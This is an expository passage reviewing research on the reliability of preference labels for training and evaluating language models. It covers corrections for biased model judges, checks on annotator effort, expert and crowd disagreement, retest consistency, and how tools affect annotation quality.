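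Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on a chatbot benchmark with expert ratings. The possible saving in human labels was below a factor of two in almost every case, and often well below. The clear exception was when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can multiply the value of human labels by up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can multiply it by up to 20.

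The theorem assumes that developers choose at random which responses people label, although a better way of choosing may save more human labels. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, which is often false. For example, a judge that runs a program's tests can be far more reliable than the model that wrote the program. The same limit applies to human judges. If a developer treats experts' labels as the truth and crowdworkers are less accurate than the new model, the crowdworkers' labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

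The theorem applies to estimating a single average for an evaluation and does not set a limit on training. The order of responses in training data is arbitrary, so people choose the first one in about half of the pairs, and b is 0.5. Any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, which violates the theorem's main condition. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of such pairs has a correlation of 0.8 with their choices, which makes 1,000 human labels worth about 2,780 for estimating an average. Training also does more than estimate an average. Its final stage searches for responses that score well, so a judge's error on 1% of prompts, which would barely change an evaluation result, can become a consistent flaw in the model's responses to those prompts.

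### Correcting the labels used in training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapted the correction to training. Their main method builds on direct preference optimization, which does without a separate reward model but still computes a penalty for each label. The new method replaces the average of these penalties with

(average penalty on all pairs, using the judge's labels) + (average difference, on the pairs that people labeled, between the penalty with the human label and the penalty with the judge's label)

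The second part is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it replaces the effect of the judge's label with that of the human label and gives this correction extra weight. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which developed the same correction for models that generate images, shows how large the weight should be. If people have labeled one pair in five, each disagreement counts five times, because it also stands for the four similar disagreements that nobody has checked. The paper also proves that the corrected penalty has the same average as one based entirely on human labels, however bad the judge is.

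Xia and colleagues also put a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. Part of this limit grows with the square root of v/n, where v is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. If a better judge cuts disagreement from 40% to 10%, this part stays the same size with a quarter as many human labels. The result requires that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices and that the trained model is not too flexible, which is hard to verify for a language model. If a different model wrote the responses that people labeled, the developer also has to reweight them by how likely the current model is to write them. A second method, debiased identity preference optimization, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's responses, but it is slower because it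 has to generate new responses throughout training.

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues took an existing set of labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a bad judge, and restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. They then trained small language models on the mixture, with and without the correction, and compared them with a model trained on all the original labels. In two further experiments, one model stood in for the people and another for the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against a fixed reference. Where they tried two settings, it gives the result for the more predictable one.

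| Task and source of the judge's labels | Method | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels from the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | Direct | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | Direct | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | Direct | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, a weaker model | Direct | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Summaries, another model | Identity | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

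With random flips, the correction recovered about 90% of the loss on summaries and dialogue, but this may not mean that a developer could replace four-fifths of its human labels with little harm to the results. A label that is wrong at random 40% of the time has a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, so by the earlier formula, adding such labels should make 1,000 human labels worth just 1,040. The good results may therefore come mainly from the 20% of pairs with restored labels. The main comparisons do not include a model trained on those pairs alone, which would test this. In a test of the identity method on summaries, giving the trusted labels extra weight raised the win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%, which fits this explanation.

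The other reason is that flipping labels at random creates random error, while the worry about model judges is shared error. The experiments with two models are closer to that problem, and the correction did less well in them. It recovered about 60% of the loss when a weaker model supplied the dialogue labels, and about 20% in the test on summaries. In the summary test, an uncorrected method beat the corrected one at the less predictable setting, 74.6% to 67.8%. Neither experiment used human labels, so they show that the method can pull a model toward a different judge, but not how well it recovers human preferences.

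The correction also works only for mistakes that show up in the human sample. If a judge undervalues warnings about liver damage, and 1% of prompts concern overdoses, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels will include about ten relevant pairs. Ten labels are too few to establish how to weigh a warning against reassurance, particularly if conscientious people disagree. The people who supply the sample also determine what counts as the judge's bias. If they are crowdworkers, the correction moves the model toward crowdworkers' views, and a nurse's view of the same pairs has no effect.

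### Why effort is hard to check

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, which assumes that the annotators were paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could check whether they were. In its model, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability e and otherwise tosses a coin. Careful annotators can still disagree. If 73% of people prefer response A, a careful annotator picks A with a probability of 73%.

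The usual way to check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count the matches. If p is the chance that a careful annotator picks A, and q the chance that the expert does, they match with a probability of

1/2 + 2 × e × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

For a question like the painkiller dose, p and q might both be 0.99. An annotator who is always careful then matches the expert 98% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches 88% of the time. About 60 checks can tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If p and q are both 0.73, the always-careful annotator matches 60.6% of the time and the other 58.5%, and telling them apart takes nearly 6,000 checks. When careful people disagree, their labels look much like coin tosses, so a company needs far more checks to verify effort on the judgment in a label than on the labor.

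Real datasets mix clear and unclear pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated that even an ideal test, given exactly how the public would divide on every pair, would need between 100 and 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four public datasets. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its choices were clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that has an expert check several hundred of them might as well hire the expert to do the annotation, but the expert's labels would then need checking too.

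Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If the always-careful annotator gives the same answer both times on 99% of pairs, the annotator who is careful 80% of the time does so on about 89%. This difference is easy to detect, and it does not depend on whether other people agree. Repeated-annotation studies have measured how consistent careful people actually are.

However, this method works only if careless annotators answer randomly. Someone who always picks the longer response is careless but consistent, and so is someone who pastes both responses into a chatbot that gives the same answer each time. Repeating pairs catches random error, which averaging would have reduced anyway, but misses careless habits that many annotators might share.

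### Paying for effort nobody can see

A company that can't observe annotators' effort can still tie their pay to signs of it. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of contract. One pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a check, such as labeling enough repeated pairs consistently. The other raises pay in proportion to the annotator's score. The annotator knows the contract and weighs the expected pay against the effort when deciding how much care to take.

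Both contracts cost the company more than it would pay if it could see effort directly, because scores depend partly on luck. A careful annotator may miss the bonus by one pair, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that possibility. Luck matters less as the number of checked labels, n, increases. The extra cost of proportional pay shrinks in line with 1/n, and Liu and colleagues proved that no contract can make it shrink faster. The extra cost of the bonus shrinks only in line with 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checked labels to 400 cuts the extra cost to about 25% of its earlier level for proportional pay and about 44% for the bonus. If annotators didn't mind risk, proportional pay would have no extra cost, however many labels were checked.

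The amount of information each check provides matters as much as the number of checks. For an annotator who is careful 80% of the time, judging pairs that divide people 73 to 27, the model implies that one repeated pair provides about 54 times as much information about effort as one comparison with an expert. Under proportional pay, a company relying on the expert would need about 54 times as many checks to achieve the same result.

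In this theory, annotators choose only how careful to be, but in practice pay can also affect which answers they give. If the nurse's pay depends on matching an expert who usually prefers the reassuring answer, she earns more by predicting the expert's choice than by using what she has seen on the ward. Her labels will then look more reliable, but the company will have paid her to leave out knowledge that a model could not have supplied.

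## Repeated-annotation studies: experts, crowdworkers and the same person asked twice

A single label on the painkiller comparison could record a firm view, a guess or a misclick. To find out which, researchers give the same pair to several people, to people from two differently recruited groups, or to the same person again some days later.

Asking the same people twice can show whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent, which asking more people once cannot. For example, 73% of choices between responses A and B might go to A because 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or because everyone leans toward A and picks it 73% of the time. Either way, two people picked at random agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so adding annotators doesn't distinguish the two cases. When asked again, people with firm views repeat their choice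 every time, while people who only lean toward A repeat theirs about 61% of the time.

Comparing groups can show whether training or background affects people's judgments. Researchers usually compare a crowd pool, recruited from the general online workforce, with an expert pool, screened for knowledge of a field. They also need to know how much people within one pool differ, since even two samples of nurses would not choose identically. Asking the same person twice won't expose a careless habit if they repeat it, and someone who remembers their first answer will also appear consistent.

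### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

In 2024, Miranda and colleagues published MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. The researchers wanted to train a system that decides which comparisons need a human annotator, and they assumed that annotators within a pool do not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested that assumption and found that the two experts labeling a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time.

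A pool of two annotators has no majority when they disagree, so Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which both pools were unanimous. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting cases where one pool recorded a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited rated the same responses, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5% of 246 unanimous cases.

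How often the pools disagree depends heavily on how splits are treated. Across all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% if every split counts as a tie, and on 29.8% if a split goes to the first response whenever one annotator chose it. The 2.5% and the 9.2% are the same 265 or so comparisons divided by different totals.

Jha attributes these differences to whom a developer hires, but they could also arise among any four people. If all annotators came from one pool and each had an 82% chance of choosing the better response, two pairs of them would both be unanimous about half the time, and in 9% of those cases they would choose opposite winners. Ruling this out would require comparing one pair of experts with another on the same items, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

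*BigCodeArena* (2025), in which people vote on code written by AI models, includes a rough version of that check. Two programmers with more than five years' experience relabeled 470 of its comparisons. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time, which is no more than they agreed with the voters on average.

The expert and crowd pools in MultiPref probably have somewhat different preferences, but the 9.2% is a poor measure of how different they are. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point if the models appear equally often.

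### Why a ranking can hide disagreement

Even so, the expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. Suppose experts prefer a model in 600 of its 1,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers choose the opposite winner in 92 of the 1,000. If 46 of these changes favor the model and 46 go against it, its total is still 600. The ranking depends only on the totals, but all 92 changes affect anyone who uses the labels individually.

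Even the ranking depended partly on chance. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the trials. By the same calculation, changing the pool would alter a 10-model ranking 86% of the time and a 20-model ranking almost always.

Jha suggests that reward models inherit the disagreement because they train on individual labels. This matters more when the disagreement follows a pattern, since random differences largely average out in training. For example, crowdworkers might regularly prefer the more reassuring answer to a medical question, while experts prefer the more complete one. If every model writes some answers of each kind, the ranking of models might be the same with either group's labels, but the reward model would learn to favor different answers.

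Developers also use individual labels to check model judges, the only use that Jha tested. Three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first judge matched the crowd 53.8% of the time and the experts 46.9%. These figures exclude comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses was reversed. Including them shrinks the gaps to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges the gap is then within the margin of error.

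It is unclear why the judges lean this way. They may have learned from crowdworkers' labels in their own training, which Jha suggests but could not test. The expert labels may also be noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha rejects an explanation based on noise because it predicts the largest gap for the steadiest judge, which had the smallest, but this is weak evidence because there were only three judges and their margins of error overlapped.

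### The same person, some days later

People are not always consistent even about their own wishes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal facts about the participant and the other did not, so nobody else was better placed to judge which suited them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases, with a move to "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, although the sample is too small to be confident of that difference.

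Ignoring such moves, we would expect a rate of 68% if people chose their usual favorite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picked the favorite would match a new label 80% of the time, more often than the participants matched themselves. A model's accuracy at predicting someone can therefore exceed that person's retest rate. The labels are still useful, because an 80% lean is a real preference that becomes clear over several labels.

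Answers to other questions are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Different annotators agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with rating scales and more than two raters, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that each annotator had a stable idea of what "similar meaning" is, and that these ideas differed between annotators.

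*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research on pathologists who examined breast biopsies. Agreement on atypia, a borderline abnormality, was 48%. When pathologists examined the same biopsy twice, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from individual pathologists' inconsistency.

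Model judges can also be inconsistent when developers change how they ask the question. Swapping the order of the responses made Jha's three judges reverse their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the output format changed, one judge repeated its label on just 47% of 500 items.

### When there may be no opinion to record

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave essentially random answers. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference datasets contain many such non-attitudes, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish four types of response:

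| Type | What lies behind the answer | How to test for it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | Repeat the same item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
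| Measurement artifact | A misread response or a misunderstood task | Change the order, and look for high ratings of obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A view the person really holds, perhaps loosely | Check that it survives the other tests and fits the person's related answers | Use it for training |

These tests can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, each may answer consistently while judging a different quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences.

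Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same annotator rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

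These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But annotators rated these exchanges as part of longer conversations, so a "You're welcome" may deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

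In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. In one pair, both requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, worded in different technical language. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. The second request, which mentioned maximizing power output, also had an average rating 15 points lower. Annotators may have reacted only to the wording, or some may have seen a difference in purpose that the researcher who matched the pairs did not.

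In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The filter compared how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of requests that the person had rated. It did not use a retest. The half with less variation gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when all the panelists came from the less variable half, and 11 when they all came from the more variable half.

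Varied ratings within a theme are weak evidence that an annotator has no opinion. One PluriHarms request asks which household items people use to injure themselves and explains that the writer wants to avoid the risks. Another asks nearly the same thing without the explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to rate the second request as more harmful, but an annotator who does so looks less consistent than one who gives every request about self-injury a 90. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of annotators can decide many verdicts, but not that the filter removed people without opinions.

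A proper retest would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents a label would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological measures were of almost no use in predicting which annotators would be inconsistent.

### Agreement among specialists

If annotators disagreed mainly because they lacked knowledge, specialists should agree with one another. Whether they do depends largely on the question. The BigCodeArena programmers agreed on 83% of comparisons after running the code and trying out the results. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 73 programmers about style, using 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The solutions in each pair solved the same problem but differed, for example, in how many explanatory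 comments they had. Three programmers rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one solution to strongly preferring the other.

On average, two programmers' ratings of the same pair were 1.74 points apart. For pairs that differed in commenting, the average gap was 1.93, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if each programmer had chosen a rating by rolling a die. All 73 programmers had earned a perfect score on a test that asked them to identify such differences, so they could tell which solution had more comments but disagreed about whether that was good. They may have had firm and opposite preferences, or no settled preference, and only asking the same programmers to rate the pairs again could show which.

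Classifying things is not necessarily easier. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments on code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Two experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments, depending on the pair.

Lawyers show a similar mixture. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. Unlike correlation, kappa is affected by differences in strictness, so the experts probably disagreed partly about how many points an answer deserved rather than which answers were better. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged whether excerpts from technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, with three experts reviewing each excerpt. Their alpha was 0.65, which the paper calls too low for strong conclusions.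 *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried to raise agreement by splitting answers into separate points for lawyers to score. Agreement on correctness improved by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed about as low as before.

The largest body of evidence on physicians comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. For it, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether a response met a written criterion, usually with two physicians per case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 35%, so kappa is only about 0.36.

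Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in physicians' decisions to differences in how lenient the physicians were, and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% varied from case to case. They describe this remainder as noise, some of it specific to a physician's reaction to a case and some due to the same physician deciding differently on different days. But it must also include real differences between responses, which physicians see in the same way. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate these parts.

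Missing information had a clearer effect. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a separate group of physicians had decided that the user's question was ambiguous or left out necessary context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical question itself had no settled answer. The last figure is surprisingly low, but the physician graders were deciding whether a response met a criterion, not which treatment they would choose. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response explains the options well. Even missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

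Psychiatrists agreed much less when they rated responses about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. For each quality, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD.

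The lowest figure was for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what a chatbot can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

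People's explanations of their choices are not always reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators compared AI-written texts, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine of the 50 noticed none of the swaps, and some annotators gave reasons for preferring the text they had rejected. The strict psychiatrist's explanation is more credible because it predicts the ratings. Few responses contained the reminder, and nearly all of them got a 2.

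Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, which averaging would erase. This is plausible for the two views on reminders, but the low correlations alone do not establish it. Their measure counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives two responses a 4 and a 5 while another gives them a 2 and a 3, they disagree about both scores but would choose the same response in a comparison. Since RLHF usually trains the reward model on such choices, some of this disagreement would not affect it.

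### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Carelessness is the simplest explanation for disagreement, and it surely accounts for some of the changed ratings in PRISM, such as a 47 for a response that only repeated the user's question. But removing a few bad annotators may not help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

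When criteria are unclear, careful raters can disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters who applied them reached substantial agreement. The criteria settled much of what the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves.

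Clearer criteria do not always remove a conflict of values, though. If the instructions had required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, both psychiatrists could have applied the rule and given the same score, but the lenient one would still have thought it a bad rule. They would then disagree about what the instructions should say rather than about the labels, and agreement statistics do not measure that.

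Asking annotators the same question twice cannot show whether they disagree because of what they know or because of what they value. The nurse who wants the frightened woman to read about liver damage would probably give the same answer next week, and so would the person who wants to reassure her. One could find out by telling both of them how common unnoticed overdoses are and asking again. If they then agree, their disagreement came from a difference in knowledge.

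Sometimes annotators disagree because one of them knows the task better. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students and LLMs classify emotional and evaluative language in TED talks. The students did not agree closely with one another, and the models' labels came closest to those of a trained linguist. A developer who took the students' disagreement as a sign that the task needed human judgment would have kept people on work that a model did better.

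High agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose ten nurses all choose the answer with the warning because they have all seen patients arrive too late. The instructions didn't require this, so their unanimous choice is still judgment as defined earlier. Ten crowdworkers who have never seen an overdose might all choose the reassuring answer. A developer who asked only one of these pools would find perfect agreement and might then leave the question to a model trained on the other pool's choices. Coyne argues that agreement is a sign of quality only if annotators are supposed to be aiming at the same target.

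Finding out what resolves a disagreement is more informative. If clearer instructions or missing facts resolve it, a developer can write these down and may be able to give the work to a model. If people change their own answers when asked again, more labels will show whether they lean one way or have no preference. A disagreement that remains after clearer instructions, added facts and repeated labels is much more likely to be a matter of judgment than one that has merely lowered kappa. None of these studies tried all three on the same pairs, so it is not known how many disagreements would remain.

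## Experiments on annotators' working conditions: question, tools, time and attention

A developer who wants better labels can hire different annotators or change how the current ones work. An annotator comparing the two painkiller answers might have a package leaflet, a search engine and a model's opinion, or only the two texts, and she might spend five minutes or ten seconds on them. Experiments that vary such conditions can help separate judgment from labor, because an annotator who finds the maximum dose with a search engine still has to decide how much a night of terror matters.

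### Asking about facts or asking about rules

One way to separate the two would be to ask annotators only about facts and let a program apply the rule. For the painkiller question, they would say whether each answer omits a serious risk, and the program would mark down any answer that does. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether something breaks a rule.

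The researchers wrote four simple rules: an office dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 online workers in each of two groups labeled each one. One group never saw the rule and only said which features were present. If a participant reported any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

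The rules depended only on the features, so the two methods should have given the same results. But the feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

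A third group answered the feature questions after learning their purpose, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". Its labels still differed from the direct verdicts, so lack of context does not explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, so they worry more about a false accusation than about a missed violation. If so, the annotators were using judgment, since the rules didn't cover how to weigh the two mistakes.

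Arithmetic may explain some of the gap, though. Someone who is asked about three features and wrongly reports an absent one 5% of the time would find a violation in 14% of photographs that have none of them. With a single question about the rule, the same error rate gives 5%. People who judged the rule directly also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests that they looked at the photographs differently. But they may also have reported fewer features because participants who had just found no violation had little reason to select any.

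The difference carried over to trained models. Classifiers trained on the feature-based labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct verdicts and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or throwing away 50–95% of the data.

These participants judged photographs and comments, so the effect on preference labels for chatbots could be larger or smaller. It is still a concern for anyone who grades responses by adding up separate criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing a vague criterion such as "high quality" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete", which makes it clearer what each annotator is rating. A developer who does this could also ask some annotators for an overall verdict and check whether it matches the result of combining the criteria by formula.

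### Giving annotators guidance and tools

The AI company Skywork tested how much annotators' tools matter while it was building a training dataset. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million to train a series of reward models. Their best model with 8 billion parameters scored higher on seven benchmarks than any earlier open reward model, including some with 70 billion.

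The pipeline has two stages. In the first, people produce "gold" labels and models produce "silver" ones:

1. Models write notes on each pair. The notes cover the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a user would want from a good response, and how to choose between these two.
2. Annotators correct the notes for some of the pairs and pick the better response. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They may consult leading models but may not leave the decision to them.
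3. A reward model trains on the silver labels and takes a test on the gold ones. For each pair it gets wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. It retrieves fewer where the reward model was right but unsure.
4. Several model judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

The team repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. The second stage uses no new human labels. A separate reward model, trained only on gold labels, checks the public labels on the millions of remaining pairs. The system keeps a label if this model and either the first reward model or the model judges agree with it. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept.

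Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked on the project for nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to around 100,000 labels, or one for every 260 pairs in the final selection.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline in its first round. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when models alone filtered the new data and by 2.3 points when people filtered it. Giving the model judges human-labeled examples added another 0.9 points. Over eight rounds, the version with human labels reached 83.0, while a version without them reached 74.5.

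These results suggest that human judgment is hard to replace, but a second experiment complicates that reading. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each, starting from a score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The model-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
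| The notes, a search engine and model tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. So people working from the text alone, as annotators often do, may have added nothing measurable.

### Whether the tools improved judgment or labor

The annotators had the same values in all three conditions. They differed in the guidance they had and in what they could look up or run, which suggests that the gain came mainly from better-supported labor.

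The choice of data also favored labor over judgment. The models' notes classed about three-quarters of the pairs as objective, and annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. The team discarded a pair if annotators could not decide which response was better. Several of the benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model recognizes correct answers in subjects such as math and coding, so a better way to weigh honesty against reassurance would hardly have affected the score.

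An appendix to the paper comes closer to separating the two. It reports how often different methods matched the gold labels on objective pairs and on subjective ones, where the right label is open to dispute:

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and models together | 87% | 77% |
| People and models, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

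Adding models to people raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 on subjective ones. Models alone trailed people by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. We would expect this pattern if models were better at supplying labor than judgment. However, the gold labels came from people who used model tools and model-written notes, which gives similar methods an advantage. The examples also raised agreement on subjective pairs by 7 points, which suggests that once someone has recorded people's judgments, models can partly extend them to similar cases.

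Models alone added only 0.1 points, but most of the gain could still have come from labor, because the annotators could search the web, run code and consult reasoning models stronger than many of the judges. No condition gave the judges the same tools without the people, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found models more reliable than annotators on math and coding questions, and say they could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for automatic labeling at scale. Their judges date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the 0.1-point gain is a poor guide to what models alone could add today.

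The notes may also have moved some judgment from people to models, because annotators read what a good response should contain before they had formed a view. The researchers acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. For example, if a note on the painkiller question listed "calm and reassuring" but left out warning signs, an annotator could follow it carefully and choose Answer B without considering the liver damage.

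### When annotators see a model's verdict

Models can also help annotators by showing them evidence or telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Online workers rated the accuracy of sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Some workers had an assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

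Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident (at most 62% of its repeated attempts gave the same verdict), it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. Verdicts, explanations and confidence scores made people rely on the assistant too much, and when it was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than people with no help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan, had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer.

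Showing raters only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the assistant decided the cases in which it was confident and people with this evidence decided the other 280, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adjusting the assistance, which a single-session study would not have revealed.

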